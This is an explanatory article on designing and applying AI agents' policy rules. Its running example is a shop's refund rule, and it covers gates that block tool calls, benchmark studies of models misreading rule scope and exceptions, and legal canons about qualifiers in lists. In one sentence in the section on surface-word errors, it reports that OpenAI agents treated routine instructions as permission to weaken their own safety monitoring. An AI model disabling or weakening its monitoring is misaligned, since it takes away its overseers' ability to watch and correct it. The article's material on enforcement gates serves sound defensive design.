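# Structured Data or Prose: How an AI Agent's Rules Should Decide When They Apply

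## Rules, conditions and who decides whether they are met

Companies that use AI agents, for example in customer service, give them written rules about which purchases to refund, which bookings to change and when to hand a customer over to a person. Most of these rules apply only in some cases, so each conversation requires a way to determine which ones apply. The AI model can do this by reading the rule and the conversation, or the software around the model can do it by checking a stored value, such as a purchase date. Lawyers who draft contracts and engineers who control access to computer systems have long had to state exactly when a rule applies, and the design of AI agents draws on both fields.

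### Agents, tool calls and policies

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent broadly as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks of several steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, "with little to no human oversight". For customer service, it is enough to define an agent more narrowly, as a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund.

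The model requests these tools but does not run them. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process. The developer describes each tool to the model, including its name and the arguments it takes. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument, such as the tool `issue_refund`, order number 1047 and amount $60. The developer's code runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, although Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search. The model reads the result and then either makes another call or writes its answer. Because ordinary code receives the request before running the operation, a developer can have that code check the call first.

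A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, distinguish these system-level instructions from user prompts, which carry the user's immediate request. The firm that built the model sets baseline rules, the company that deploys it adds its own, and the user's preferences rank lowest. If a system instruction tells the model to avoid content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, the model should refuse. System prompts can also carry facts. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the example of the current date, which the Claude website and apps supply to the model at the start of every conversation.

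The word "policy" needs defining because it has many meanings, several of which Baracaldo (2026) collects in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Security engineers use it for formal rules about who may access which data. Application developers use it for limits on an agent's workflow and checks on its output. AI researchers often use it for norms of behaviour, such as not flattering the user, and in reinforcement learning (training by reward) it can refer to the trained model. For a company's agent, the relevant meaning is the set of rules that the company gives it. This is closest to Baracaldo's category of business compliance and logic, which includes rules on when a traveller may change a flight for free and when someone may claim on insurance.

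A rule has a condition, or trigger, which determines when it applies, and a consequence, which follows when it does. Logicians call these the antecedent and the consequent. In "If John is a thief, then he is punishable", an example from *The relevance of a rule’s antecedent for the rule’s consequent*, the condition is that John is a thief and the consequence is that he is punishable. Rules for computers can have the same two parts. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write policies in Datalog, a logic language that grew out of database research, where each rule has a "head" (the consequence) and a "body" (the condition). One of their rules denies an action if it is a call to a protected service and nobody has approved it.

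### A refund rule

Take a shop that sells single orders and subscriptions, and that gives its agent this rule:

> Agents may refund orders and subscriptions bought in the last 30 days, unless the customer is abusive.

The consequence is permission to issue a refund, and the rest of the sentence is the condition. "May" only grants permission, so suppose the shop also wants its agent to refuse any refund that the rule does not permit. The agent can easily apply this rule to most customers, but the rule contains three different difficulties.

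The purchase date is the easiest of these conditions to check. The shop recorded it at the time of sale, so anyone with access to the record can find the correct date and count the days, even if the customer remembers it wrong.

Scope is harder to settle. The scope of a rule is the set of cases it covers, and the scope of a phrase includes the words it applies to. "Bought in the last 30 days" comes straight after "subscriptions". A reader can apply the limit to both orders and subscriptions (the both-items reading) or to subscriptions alone, in which case orders of any age qualify (the subscriptions-only reading). Looking up more facts about the customer will not help, because the wording is ambiguous.

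Suppose that on 5 December a polite customer asks for a refund on an order from 26 October, 40 days earlier. On the both-items reading the order is ten days too old and the agent should refuse. On the subscriptions-only reading orders have no time limit and the agent may pay. Written out as logic, with "age" for the number of days since purchase, the two readings are:

- Both-items: (order or subscription) and age ≤ 30 and not abusive.
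- Subscriptions-only: (order or (subscription and age ≤ 30)) and not abusive.

For a customer who is not abusive, they give these results:

| Purchase | Both-items reading | Subscriptions-only reading |
|---|---|---|
| Order, 10 days old | Refund | Refund |
| Order, 40 days old | Refuse | Refund |
| Subscription, 10 days old | Refund | Refund |
| Subscription, 40 days old | Refuse | Refuse |

The readings give different results only for old orders. A shop that tested its agent on recent purchases and lapsed subscriptions would therefore see correct behaviour whichever reading the agent used.

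"Abusive" raises a different problem because it calls for judgement. A customer who sends a single insult after a parcel goes missing could count as abusive, and so, in a different sense, could a polite customer who sends back a worn coat every month. The rule also leaves open whether last year's conduct matters or only today's. Baracaldo separates strict definitions from fuzzy ones. In content moderation, for example, a list of forbidden words is strict, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy. The shop could make its rule strict by defining an abusive customer as one who types a word on a list. Code could test that easily, but it would be a different rule, and it would not cover the polite customer who returns worn coats.

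Policies for agents commonly mix conditions that can be checked against records with conditions that someone has to judge. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, includes a full written policy for an airline. If the traveller has not yet flown any part of the trip, the agent may cancel a booking when any one of four things is true: the traveller booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the traveller has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The booking time and cabin class are in the airline's records, but the traveller has to give the reason, and someone then has to compare it with what the insurance covers.

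### Fields and typed state

A field is a named value of a fixed type that the system supplies. The type limits what the value can be: a number, a date, true or false, or one item from a list. For the customer with the 40-day-old order, the shop's system might hold this record:

| Field | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `item_type` | order or subscription | order |
| `purchase_date` | date | 26 October 2026 |
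| `account_status` | active, suspended or closed | active |
| `current_date` | date | 5 December 2026 |

The typed state consists of all the fields that describe the user, the request and the situation at a given moment. These fields don't all have to come from a customer database. Palumbo and colleagues also give their system facts about events, such as which tool the agent is calling, and about which earlier messages or results may have influenced that call.

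With a typed state, parts of the refund rule become predicates, which are tests that return true or false. To test "purchase is at most 30 days old", code subtracts `purchase_date` from `current_date`, gets 40, and returns false. The predicate "the item is an order" returns true. A prose condition is a condition in ordinary language that depends on the model's reading, such as "unless the customer is abusive".

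The agent can't rely on `account_status` to determine whether a customer is being abusive in the current conversation. If the shop's staff suspend customers who threaten them, a value of "suspended" records a person's judgement about earlier conduct, and a customer whose account is active may still be abusive today. The shop could add an `is_abusive` field, but somebody or something would have to judge whether the customer was abusive before the field had a value.

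### Four ways to divide the work

Using a rule involves three jobs: deciding the facts of the case, applying the rule to them, and enforcing the result. Most designs divide these jobs between the model and the surrounding system in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides the facts | Who applies the rule | Who enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | Model, from the conversation | Model | Model, by not making the call |
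| Field in context | System | Model | Model, by not making the call |
| Filtered rules | System | System tests the condition; model follows the instructions it receives | Model, unless the system also removes the tool |
| Gate | System | System | System, by blocking the call |

If the shop uses only prose, it puts the refund rule in the system prompt and leaves the rest to the model. Suppose a customer writes that the order arrived "about a month ago". The model then has to estimate the age of the purchase, interpret the rule, judge the customer's manners and decide whether to call the refund tool. If it calls the tool, the tool pays the refund. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives a similar description of companies' agents, in which the model sees the policy in its system prompt and compliance depends on the model's reasoning. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please policy enforcement"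 for asking a model in a prompt to obey a policy.

The field-in-context arrangement replaces the customer's recollection with a record. The system looks up the purchase date and places it where the model can read it, in the system prompt or in the result of a tool call. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* works this way for its 24-hour condition. The current time stands at the top of the policy, each reservation has a creation time, and the model does the subtraction. The policy also warns that the API, the interface through which the agent's calls reach the booking system, does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must do so before it calls. In the shop, the model would now have the right date for the 40-day-old order. It would still have to choose between the both-items and the subscriptions-only reading, and it would choose afresh in every conversation. (Which cases a model takes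 a written rule to cover is something researchers can test by experiment.)

When the rules are filtered, code evaluates the fields first, and the model receives only the instructions that fit the case. If the shop has adopted the both-items reading, the model serving the customer with the old order might receive the line "This purchase is not refundable; explain this politely" without the words "bought in the last 30 days". In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a customer-support agent this way. They represent a company's procedure as a graph of steps, with tests on the links between them, such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`. After each tool call, a control program evaluates the tests, picks the next step, and replaces the model's prompt with the one for that step. Their comparison agent has the whole procedure in one fixed prompt, with every branch written as an if-then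 statement. The control program also changes which tools the model can call, which enforces some of the rules. Without that restriction, a model that ignored its instructions could still call the refund tool.

A gate is a check between the agent and its tools that can block a tool call, whether the model has seen the whole rule or none of it. When the model calls the refund tool for the 40-day-old order, the gate checks the fields and blocks the call because the both-items reading allows only 30 days. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, the agent then receives feedback about the denial, so it can try something else or explain the refusal to the customer. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts as facts only the results of real tool calls and what the user has written, not the model's own claims.

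Gates are also on the market. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, describes one that runs outside the agent's code and passes each request to a policy engine, a program that evaluates formal rules and returns allow or deny. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to be a refund tool, which only a user named John may operate, for refunds of $500 or less. (The code under the example tests for an amount below 500, so John could not refund exactly $500.)

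A single product can combine several arrangements. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, uses the prose-only arrangement when it loads a file of written instructions at the start of each session and treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". Developers can also write rules that load only when the agent works with certain files. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a rule for one folder of program code, which does not load in a session that deals only with documentation. Here the file path serves as the field, and the rules are filtered. Developers can also install a hook, a handler that runs at a fixed moment. A hook that runs just before a tool call can deny the call. Some hooks use a model instead of fixed code to make the decision. Such a hook can block an action as a gate does, but its condition is still written in prose.

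The shop can likewise choose an arrangement for each condition separately. A gate could test the item type and purchase date while the model judged from the conversation whether the customer was abusive. The scope question is harder to split up this way. With prose only or a field in context, the model settles it each time a customer asks. To filter the rules or build a gate, a programmer has to choose one of the two logical formulas in advance, and the system will then treat every old order the same way, even if the shop intended the other reading.

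## How models misread which cases a written rule covers

When a company relies on prose, even if it also puts a few fields in the context, the model has to work out which cases each rule covers. Some researchers have studied this by altering the internal state of small models as the models applied a simple rule. Others have given large models long policies and counted the mistakes. Models react to words that the rule and the conversation happen to share, apply exceptions to cases that don't qualify, overlook the relevant rule, and attach exceptions to the wrong clause.

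### Inside a model that applies an if-then rule

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for the layers at which a model has computed whether a rule's condition is true. Their rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight examples and a new number, and the model completed it with one word.

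The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the model on a base prompt and on a different "donor" prompt. They then replaced the base run's numbers for the last token at one layer with the donor's, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the answer changed. Repeating this at every layer showed where the model carried information that affected its answer.

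In an ordinary donor prompt, changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both the condition, from true to false, and the answer, from dog to cat. A changed answer therefore doesn't show whether the copied values hold the outcome of the test or the answer itself. To separate the two, the researchers reversed the rule in some of the donor prompts, so that a number above 5 meant cat.

| Donor prompt | Condition in the donor | Donor's own answer | Base run's answer if the layer holds the condition's outcome | Base run's answer if the layer holds the answer word |
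|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, low number | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Reversed rule, high number | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Reversed rule, low number | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

(The base prompt has the original rule and a high number, so its answer without any patching is dog.)

In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, patches at layers 20 to 22 carried the result of testing the condition. Copying from the prompt with the reversed rule and a low number changed the answer in at least 97% of cases, even though that prompt produced the same answer as the base prompt. Copying from the prompt with the reversed rule and a high number had no effect. These results reversed at layer 23, where patches carried the answer word instead. The model therefore held the result of the test for a few layers before turning it into an answer. Swapping this result made the model respond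 as if a high number were a low one, while the rule and number in its prompt stayed the same.

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment on two other open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and in six languages. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met the criterion they had fixed in advance, and Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly missed it. In Gemma-3-4B, they found a similar band of layers for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel. They did not find a reusable component for the step from the condition to the answer. A patch trained to switch "dog" and "cat" did almost nothing when the answers were "fox" and "owl".

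These models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the rule had one condition and no exceptions. The researchers also analysed only cases that the model had answered correctly, so the study provides little evidence about why large models misapply complicated policies. But it does show one way an error could arise. If a model tests the condition incorrectly, the later layers can work normally and still produce the wrong action. Researchers can't patch commercial models whose internals are private, so they have to study mistakes through the models' answers.

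### Reacting to surface words

A guardrail is a model or program that checks conversations for breaches of a policy. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten large models as guardrails. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity, and to write three policies for each conversation. Each guardrail model read a conversation and one policy, and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

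In the easiest of the three policies, the model could judge each rule separately. The next added exceptions, along with rules that made another rule stricter in certain circumstances. In the hardest, the researchers rewrote the rules around fictional concepts that the model had to learn from the policy itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did best on the researchers' main measure, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases under the easiest policy, 35.3% under the second and 12.9% under the hardest.

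One rule stated that the chatbot "must not suggest that AI contributions could qualify for co-authorship" based on how much text the AI had written. A user asked about a paper that an AI had mostly written. The chatbot replied that some people might argue the AI deserved credit, but that most academic guidelines don't allow an AI to be a co-author. GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation because it relied on the words about credit for a large portion of the text and missed that the chatbot was reporting other people's view and then rejecting it. The researchers attributed 54% of a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on this type of rule to similar matching of surface wording.

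GPT-5.5 also ignored qualifiers. Another rule forbade the chatbot from giving retention schedules for biometric data with "exact time periods or exact deletion deadlines". The chatbot had advised a user to "delete it after the event, perhaps", which is neither exact nor a deadline, but GPT-5.5 flagged it anyway. Ignored qualifiers accounted for 58% of the sampled errors on rules that were close to the topic of the conversation but did not apply to it.

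An agent with the shop's refund rule could make the same mistakes. A polite customer might write, "My last seller was abusive, so thank you for being patient," which contains the word from the rule's exception. Agents in use can also read an instruction too broadly. In October 2026, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

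The low *SafePyramid* percentages come partly from the scoring. The model gets credit for a case only if its whole list matches the answer key, and a longer policy gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors. With 16 rules, it would get the whole list right about 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶). The table compares this hypothetical model with GPT-5.5. "Near match" is a looser score that allows about one missed rule and one wrongly flagged rule in a typical case.

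| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, exact match | GPT-5.5, near match | Exact match at 96% per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 84.8% | 52% |
| With exceptions and conditional rules | 29 | 35.3% | 74.6% | 31% |
| With fictional concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 44.5% | 26% |

The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is about what one would expect from the longer list alone. With the fictional concepts, GPT-5.5 did much worse than the imaginary model, so the individual rules must have become harder to apply. For a shop, the near-match score is in some ways more informative, since a refund usually depends on only a few rules. But a near match could still get the refund wrong if the one misjudged rule decided it.

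The answer key may also contain mistakes, because its labels come from three language models voting on whether the chatbot had broken each rule. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the full task, so nobody knows how far the models fall short of a trained reviewer.

### Exceptions that apply too easily

When the *SafePyramid* policies contained exceptions, those exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition.

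In 43% of its sampled errors on exceptions, GPT-5.5 applied an exception that was not active. In one case, the main rule restricted what a chatbot could say about criteria for identifying child abuse in religious ceremonies. An exception waived this rule if the user asked exclusively about the ethical balance between religious freedom and child welfare, and the chatbot then had to present that question as unresolved. The user asked about the balance but also asked for detailed criteria for abuse in exorcisms, so the exception did not apply. GPT-5.5 applied it because of the ethics question, missed the word "exclusively", and reported that the chatbot had broken the exception's requirement.

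GPT-5.5 made a different mistake with conditional rules, which only change what a main rule requires. For example, a conditional rule might require a chatbot that names its legal sources to add a warning when the user is a journalist. If the chatbot leaves out the warning, it has broken the main rule about sources. GPT-5.5 usually got this right when the policy was in ordinary language. When the policy used fictional concepts, it often listed the conditional rule as a separate violation, and the rate of wrongly flagged conditional rules rose from 2% to 26% per case.

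More computation helped with these interactions. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at the lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings they tested, which control how much the model works through a problem before answering. The higher setting raised the model's average matching score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with fictional concepts. It made little difference when the rules were separate.

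They also gave GPT-5.5 one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affected it. On policies with exceptions, its exact-match score rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. On separate rules it fell from 54.0% to 47.8%, so a shorter prompt does not always help. The gain on policies with exceptions supports filtering rules before they reach the model, as long as the filter keeps each rule together with its exceptions.

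### Missing the rule that applies

A guardrail in *SafePyramid* is given the whole policy. Many company agents have to search for the relevant rule first, and the facts of the case may be spread over several files. The benchmark *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 models on 240 tasks of this kind, covering tax, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, game rules and PostgreSQL, a database program. The models could search the files and run code.

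The researchers tested separately whether a model could find the right rules and whether it could apply them. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored highest on both, with 62.5 out of 100 for finding the rules and 60.4 for applying the correct rules when the researchers supplied them. It scored 55.3 when it had to do both.

The score of 60.4 counts each wrong answer as zero and each right answer according to the quality of its reasoning, which another model judged. GPT-6.1-Sol must therefore have answered at least 60% of the tasks correctly, and probably more.

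In one tax case, a taxpayer had a long-term capital gain of $35,000 and a short-term loss of $5,000. A rule in one of the source files required combining them into a net gain of $30,000 before calculating the tax. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash did not find that rule, so it used the loss alone as the net gain and calculated a tax of $16,564 instead of $15,644. When the researchers supplied the rules, the model got the right answer and took six steps instead of fifteen.

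Models also misapplied rules that they had found. In a game scenario, a protective spell saved a character from the first blow that would have reduced its health to zero, and then ended. Qwen3.8-Flash found the spell's rule but treated the spell as still active after it had ended, so it misjudged everything that happened to the character afterwards. GPT-6.1-Sol kept track of the change. Similarly, an agent for a shop that allows each customer one goodwill refund has to know the rule and also notice when a customer has already used the refund.

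The researchers traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures on the combined task to its earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the model had the relevant evidence but chose the wrong set of rules. The average score across all models fell from 76.5 on combined tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on those with 14 or more. But the number of rules can't fully explain the drop. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax tasks, which involved 12 rules on average, and 25 on PostgreSQL tasks, which involved 14.

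*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 200 rules directly into the prompt, so the model did not have to search through files. Five of the rules mattered for each question, and the prompt asked the model to cite the rules it used. When all five came from the same type of source, such as contracts, the best model cited 73% of them. When they came from different types, the best result was 62.5%. *RuleWeaver* also tested three models with fewer rules. One of them, MiniMax-M2.7, cited 85% of the relevant rules when the prompt contained only those five and 59% when it contained all 200.

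About two-thirds of the answers that cited all five of the right rules still misapplied at least one of them. The researchers built the rules by adding six types of complications. Models did worst on rules with exceptions, applying them correctly 34.6% of the time, but the other types were not much easier, and the best result for any type was only 42.7%.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. The researchers switched off reasoning modes where possible, and the *SafePyramid* results suggest that reasoning helps most when rules interact. The researchers also complicated each rule over five rounds, making it more convoluted than most companies would write. A model that used a rule without citing its number got no credit for finding it.

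### Attaching an exception to the wrong clause

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu and colleagues use a small refund policy as an example: customers can return items within 7 days, opened items are not refundable, and defective items still are. A model could quote all three rules accurately and still misread which cases the exception for defective items covers. Suppose a customer returns an opened, defective item after 20 days. If the exception only lifts the ban on opened items, the 7-day limit still applies and the shop should refuse a refund. If it also lifts the time limit, the shop should give one.

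*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormBench, a benchmark that tests for this problem with 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. About 500 are official English translations of Chinese provisions also in the benchmark. The paper's main concern is "silent scope omission", in which a model applies the general rule but leaves out an exception, or an exception to an exception. The result can look correct until a customer's case falls under the missing exception.

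The models had to turn each provision into a tree. Every branch gives a set of conditions and a consequence, and points to the words in the provision that support them. If the general rule has conditions *C* and an exception applies when *T* is true, the tree must have two branches:

- *C* and not *T*: the general rule's consequence follows.
- *C* and *T*: the exception's consequence follows.

On the reading that keeps the time limit for defective items, the shop's policy on returns within 7 days has these branches:

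- Within 7 days, and not opened: refund.
- Within 7 days, opened, and not defective: refuse.
- Within 7 days, opened, and defective: refund.

The format makes a missing exception easier to notice. If a model left out the exception for defective items, the third branch would be missing, and the second would no longer contain "not defective". But the format does not ensure that the model puts the exception in the right place. A model that misread the rule as setting no time limit for defective items could draw an equally tidy tree, with a branch allowing a refund for any defective item.

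Chen and colleagues compared the models' trees with trees that legally trained annotators had checked and corrected. They used scores from 0 to 1 that penalise both missing and extra items. Gemini 3 Pro, in a preview version, scored 0.45 for picking out the right words and labelling them, and 0.25 for connecting them correctly. It was far from perfect at finding the words, but it was considerably worse at working out how they fitted together. The scores for connections fell further as exceptions nested:

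| Model | No exception | One exception | Exception to an exception, or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The researchers report that the decline remained when they compared provisions of similar length. This helps rule out length as the cause, since longer provisions tend to have more exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often got the overall structure of the nested exceptions right but attached its branches to the wrong words.

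A score of 0.22 does not mean that a model would decide only 22% of cases correctly. The models scored poorly even on provisions with no exceptions, which suggests that the format itself is difficult. The annotators struggled with it too: when two of them worked independently on the same complex passage, they agreed exactly on how the exceptions attached only 66% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on provisions in Chinese and English, but its trees for the two versions of the same provision often differed, scoring only 0.38 for agreement. A company that writes its policy in two languages could therefore have an agent that applies different rules to different customers.

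Giving a model the tree does not reliably improve its decisions. Chen and colleagues tested this on legal questions whose answers depended on an exception. Adding a tree to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 25.7% to 32.0% but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 42.2% to 38.0%. The strongest models in the study date from late 2025, so the scores may be out of date. The distinction between finding an exception and attaching it correctly still applies to any model.

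### Consistent errors and silent changes

Some misreadings are so consistent that asking the model again does not help. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law about who may join a spacecraft's crew. Applicants normally need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. As a formula, an applicant meets this part of the law if:

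(hours ≥ 500 and has a licence) or (age ≥ 60 and the mission is not orbital) or hours ≥ 1,000.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant every time. Most of the models that failed such cases treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

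In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. In all seven errors, it rejected someone who qualified. It was rerun ten times on each of those cases and was wrong all 70 times, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have corrected the errors.

They then tried to fix the problem with a revised prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently. The model wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it now also accepted 20 people who did not qualify, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A shop that tried to correct an overly strict refund agent this way could start paying refunds that its policy does not allow, and it would not find out unless it also tested cases the agent had previously got right.

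When the researchers repeated their tests in April, most of the failures had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from about 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases had risen from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt and test code. Neither company had announced a new version. The providers might have changed the models themselves or a default setting, and a customer can't tell which. These changes were improvements, but a company that had tested its agent in March would not have known that the agent's behaviour had changed, and the next change could make it worse.

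Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results because they work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine that competes with this use of language models. In Aethis's system, a language model helps translate a law into formal rules, which ordinary software then applies. The engine got all 225 cases in the main benchmark right, but the researchers measured this against their own encoding of the rules. The score therefore shows that the software applies a formula consistently but, as they acknowledge, not that the formula matches the law. On 20 additional insurance cases, which they designed to be difficult, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting matched the engine's perfect score.

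### Tasks that models already do well

The same study includes two sets of cases from real UK nationality law, on the Life in the UK test and the English language requirement. The leading models tested answered all 99 cases correctly. These rules have several alternative ways to qualify but lack the nested exceptions of the spacecraft law. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, scored only 48.8% on the language cases, so a company can't assume that a cheap model will do as well.

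Current models also do well on some longer calculations. In *RuleTrek*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.3 on tax tasks when given the correct rules, and several other models scored above 85. The small models in Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiments answered at least 93% of their simple number questions correctly. A modern model given the purchase date and a plain 30-day limit should therefore make few mistakes. The evidence gives more reason to worry about long policies with interacting exceptions, or about rules the agent has to find itself.

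Models have improved unevenly within the past year. On *RuleTrek*'s combined task, GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 and the newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 55.3. Most of this gain came from applying rules better, since the two models' scores for finding the right rules were close, at 60.2 and 62.5. Yuan and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so a model that scores higher may have been available in October 2026.

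A shop can't use these benchmarks to estimate how often its agent would mishandle an ordinary refund, because their designers sought out hard cases. Zhang and colleagues added rules that nearly applied, Chen and colleagues favoured provisions with exceptions, and the spacecraft law exists only as a test. Even *RuleTrek*, which takes its rules from real sources, uses a language model to write the cases. A shop would have to test its own policy on its own customers' requests, including old orders and other cases that a rule only just covers or excludes.

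The designers also tried to give each question a definite answer. Reviewers for *SafePyramid* removed the ambiguous cases they found, and reviewers for *RuleTrek* revised questions that had more than one valid answer. NormBench keeps some ambiguous passages, about 9% of the total, and labels them as ambiguous. The scores therefore mostly measure how models handle rules whose meaning is settled. They are little help in predicting which reading a model would choose for an ambiguous phrase such as "orders and subscriptions bought in the last 30 days".

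## What lawyers know about the scope of a condition

Courts often have to decide what phrases like "orders and subscriptions bought in the last 30 days" cover. They use rules of thumb called canons of construction, including some for deciding which words a qualifier applies to. Lawyers who draft laws and contracts try to avoid the problem by wording a rule to have only one reading. Both skills matter for an agent's policy, because the model has to interpret the wording much as a judge would, and the company can still change the wording.

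### Canons about lists

Under the rule of the last antecedent, a qualifier applies only to the noun or phrase just before it. In the shop's refund rule, "bought in the last 30 days" follows "subscriptions", so the limit would apply to subscriptions but not to orders. Under this subscriptions-only reading, the customer with the 40-day-old order could get a refund.

Under the series-qualifier canon, a qualifier at the end of a list of parallel nouns or verbs normally applies to the whole list. "Orders and subscriptions" is a list of two parallel nouns, so the limit would cover both, and the agent should refuse the same customer.

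Lawyers don't treat either canon as absolute. *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent* (2022) compares several statements of the last-antecedent rule and finds that they differ in strength. In one version, a qualifying phrase "ordinarily" applies to the last antecedent, and in another it "generally" applies to the nearest reasonable one.

Two canons deal with things that a list doesn't mention. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the listed ones. If the shop's rule allowed refunds on "shirts, coats, shoes and other items", a court might decide that "other items" meant clothing and did not include a gift card. *Expressio unius est exclusio alterius* means that mentioning one thing excludes another. The shop's actual rule mentions orders and subscriptions, which suggests that it doesn't cover gift cards. But this inference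 is weak if whoever wrote the rule never thought about them.

### The canons in court

Pauline Thomas worked as an elevator operator until the job disappeared, and then applied for disability benefits. To qualify, an applicant had to be unable to do either "his previous work" or "any other kind of substantial gainful work which exists in the national economy". Thomas could still operate an elevator, but argued that such jobs no longer existed in significant numbers. Her argument mattered only if "which exists in the national economy" also applied to "previous work".

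In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thomas. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied on the last-antecedent rule and illustrated it with parents who leave a teenage son at home for the weekend and warn him not to "throw a party or engage in any other activity that damages the house". If he throws a party, they can punish him even if the house is undamaged. The Court held that the government agency's reading of the benefits law was reasonable, which was enough under the approach courts took to agencies at the time. It did not decide that this was the only possible reading.

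The Court applied the rule to a list of parallel terms in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). Avondale Lockhart had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. The law set a ten-year minimum sentence for anyone already convicted in state court of one of three kinds of crime: "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexually abusing an adult, so he would avoid the minimum if "involving a minor or ward" applied to all three crimes. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the phrase applied only to the last crime and that Lockhart was therefore subject to the minimum.

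Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the example of a baseball manager who asks scouts for a defensive catcher, a quick-footed shortstop, or a pitcher from the Kansas City Royals. The scouts would look for the pitcher in Kansas City and for the others anywhere. The opinion also relied on the headings in a related chapter of federal law, which listed similar crimes in the same order and mentioned minors or wards only in the third heading.

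Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Lockhart* opens with the example of a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". A listener would understand that the actor and director must also be involved with that movie. Kagan accepted that the last-antecedent rule applies when the items are too different to share the qualifier, as in "a President, Supreme Court Justice, or actor involved with Star Wars".

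Five years later, Sotomayor wrote the opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), and this time the Court applied the qualifier to the whole list. Noah Duguid had received security texts from Facebook, though he had never had an account. He sued under a law that restricts automatic dialling systems, defined as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and can dial those numbers. Facebook's system stored numbers but did not use such a generator. Duguid argued that the phrase after the comma applied only to "produce", so the law covered a system that only stored and dialled numbers. The Court held that the phrase also applied to "store", and Duguid lost.

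The Court cited the series-qualifier canon and took the comma before "using" as evidence that the phrase applied to everything before it. It also noted that Duguid's reading would make almost every modern mobile phone an automatic dialling system. The opinion said the last-antecedent rule would not have helped Duguid, because the last antecedent was "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce". A judge who has chosen a canon may therefore still have to argue about how to apply it.

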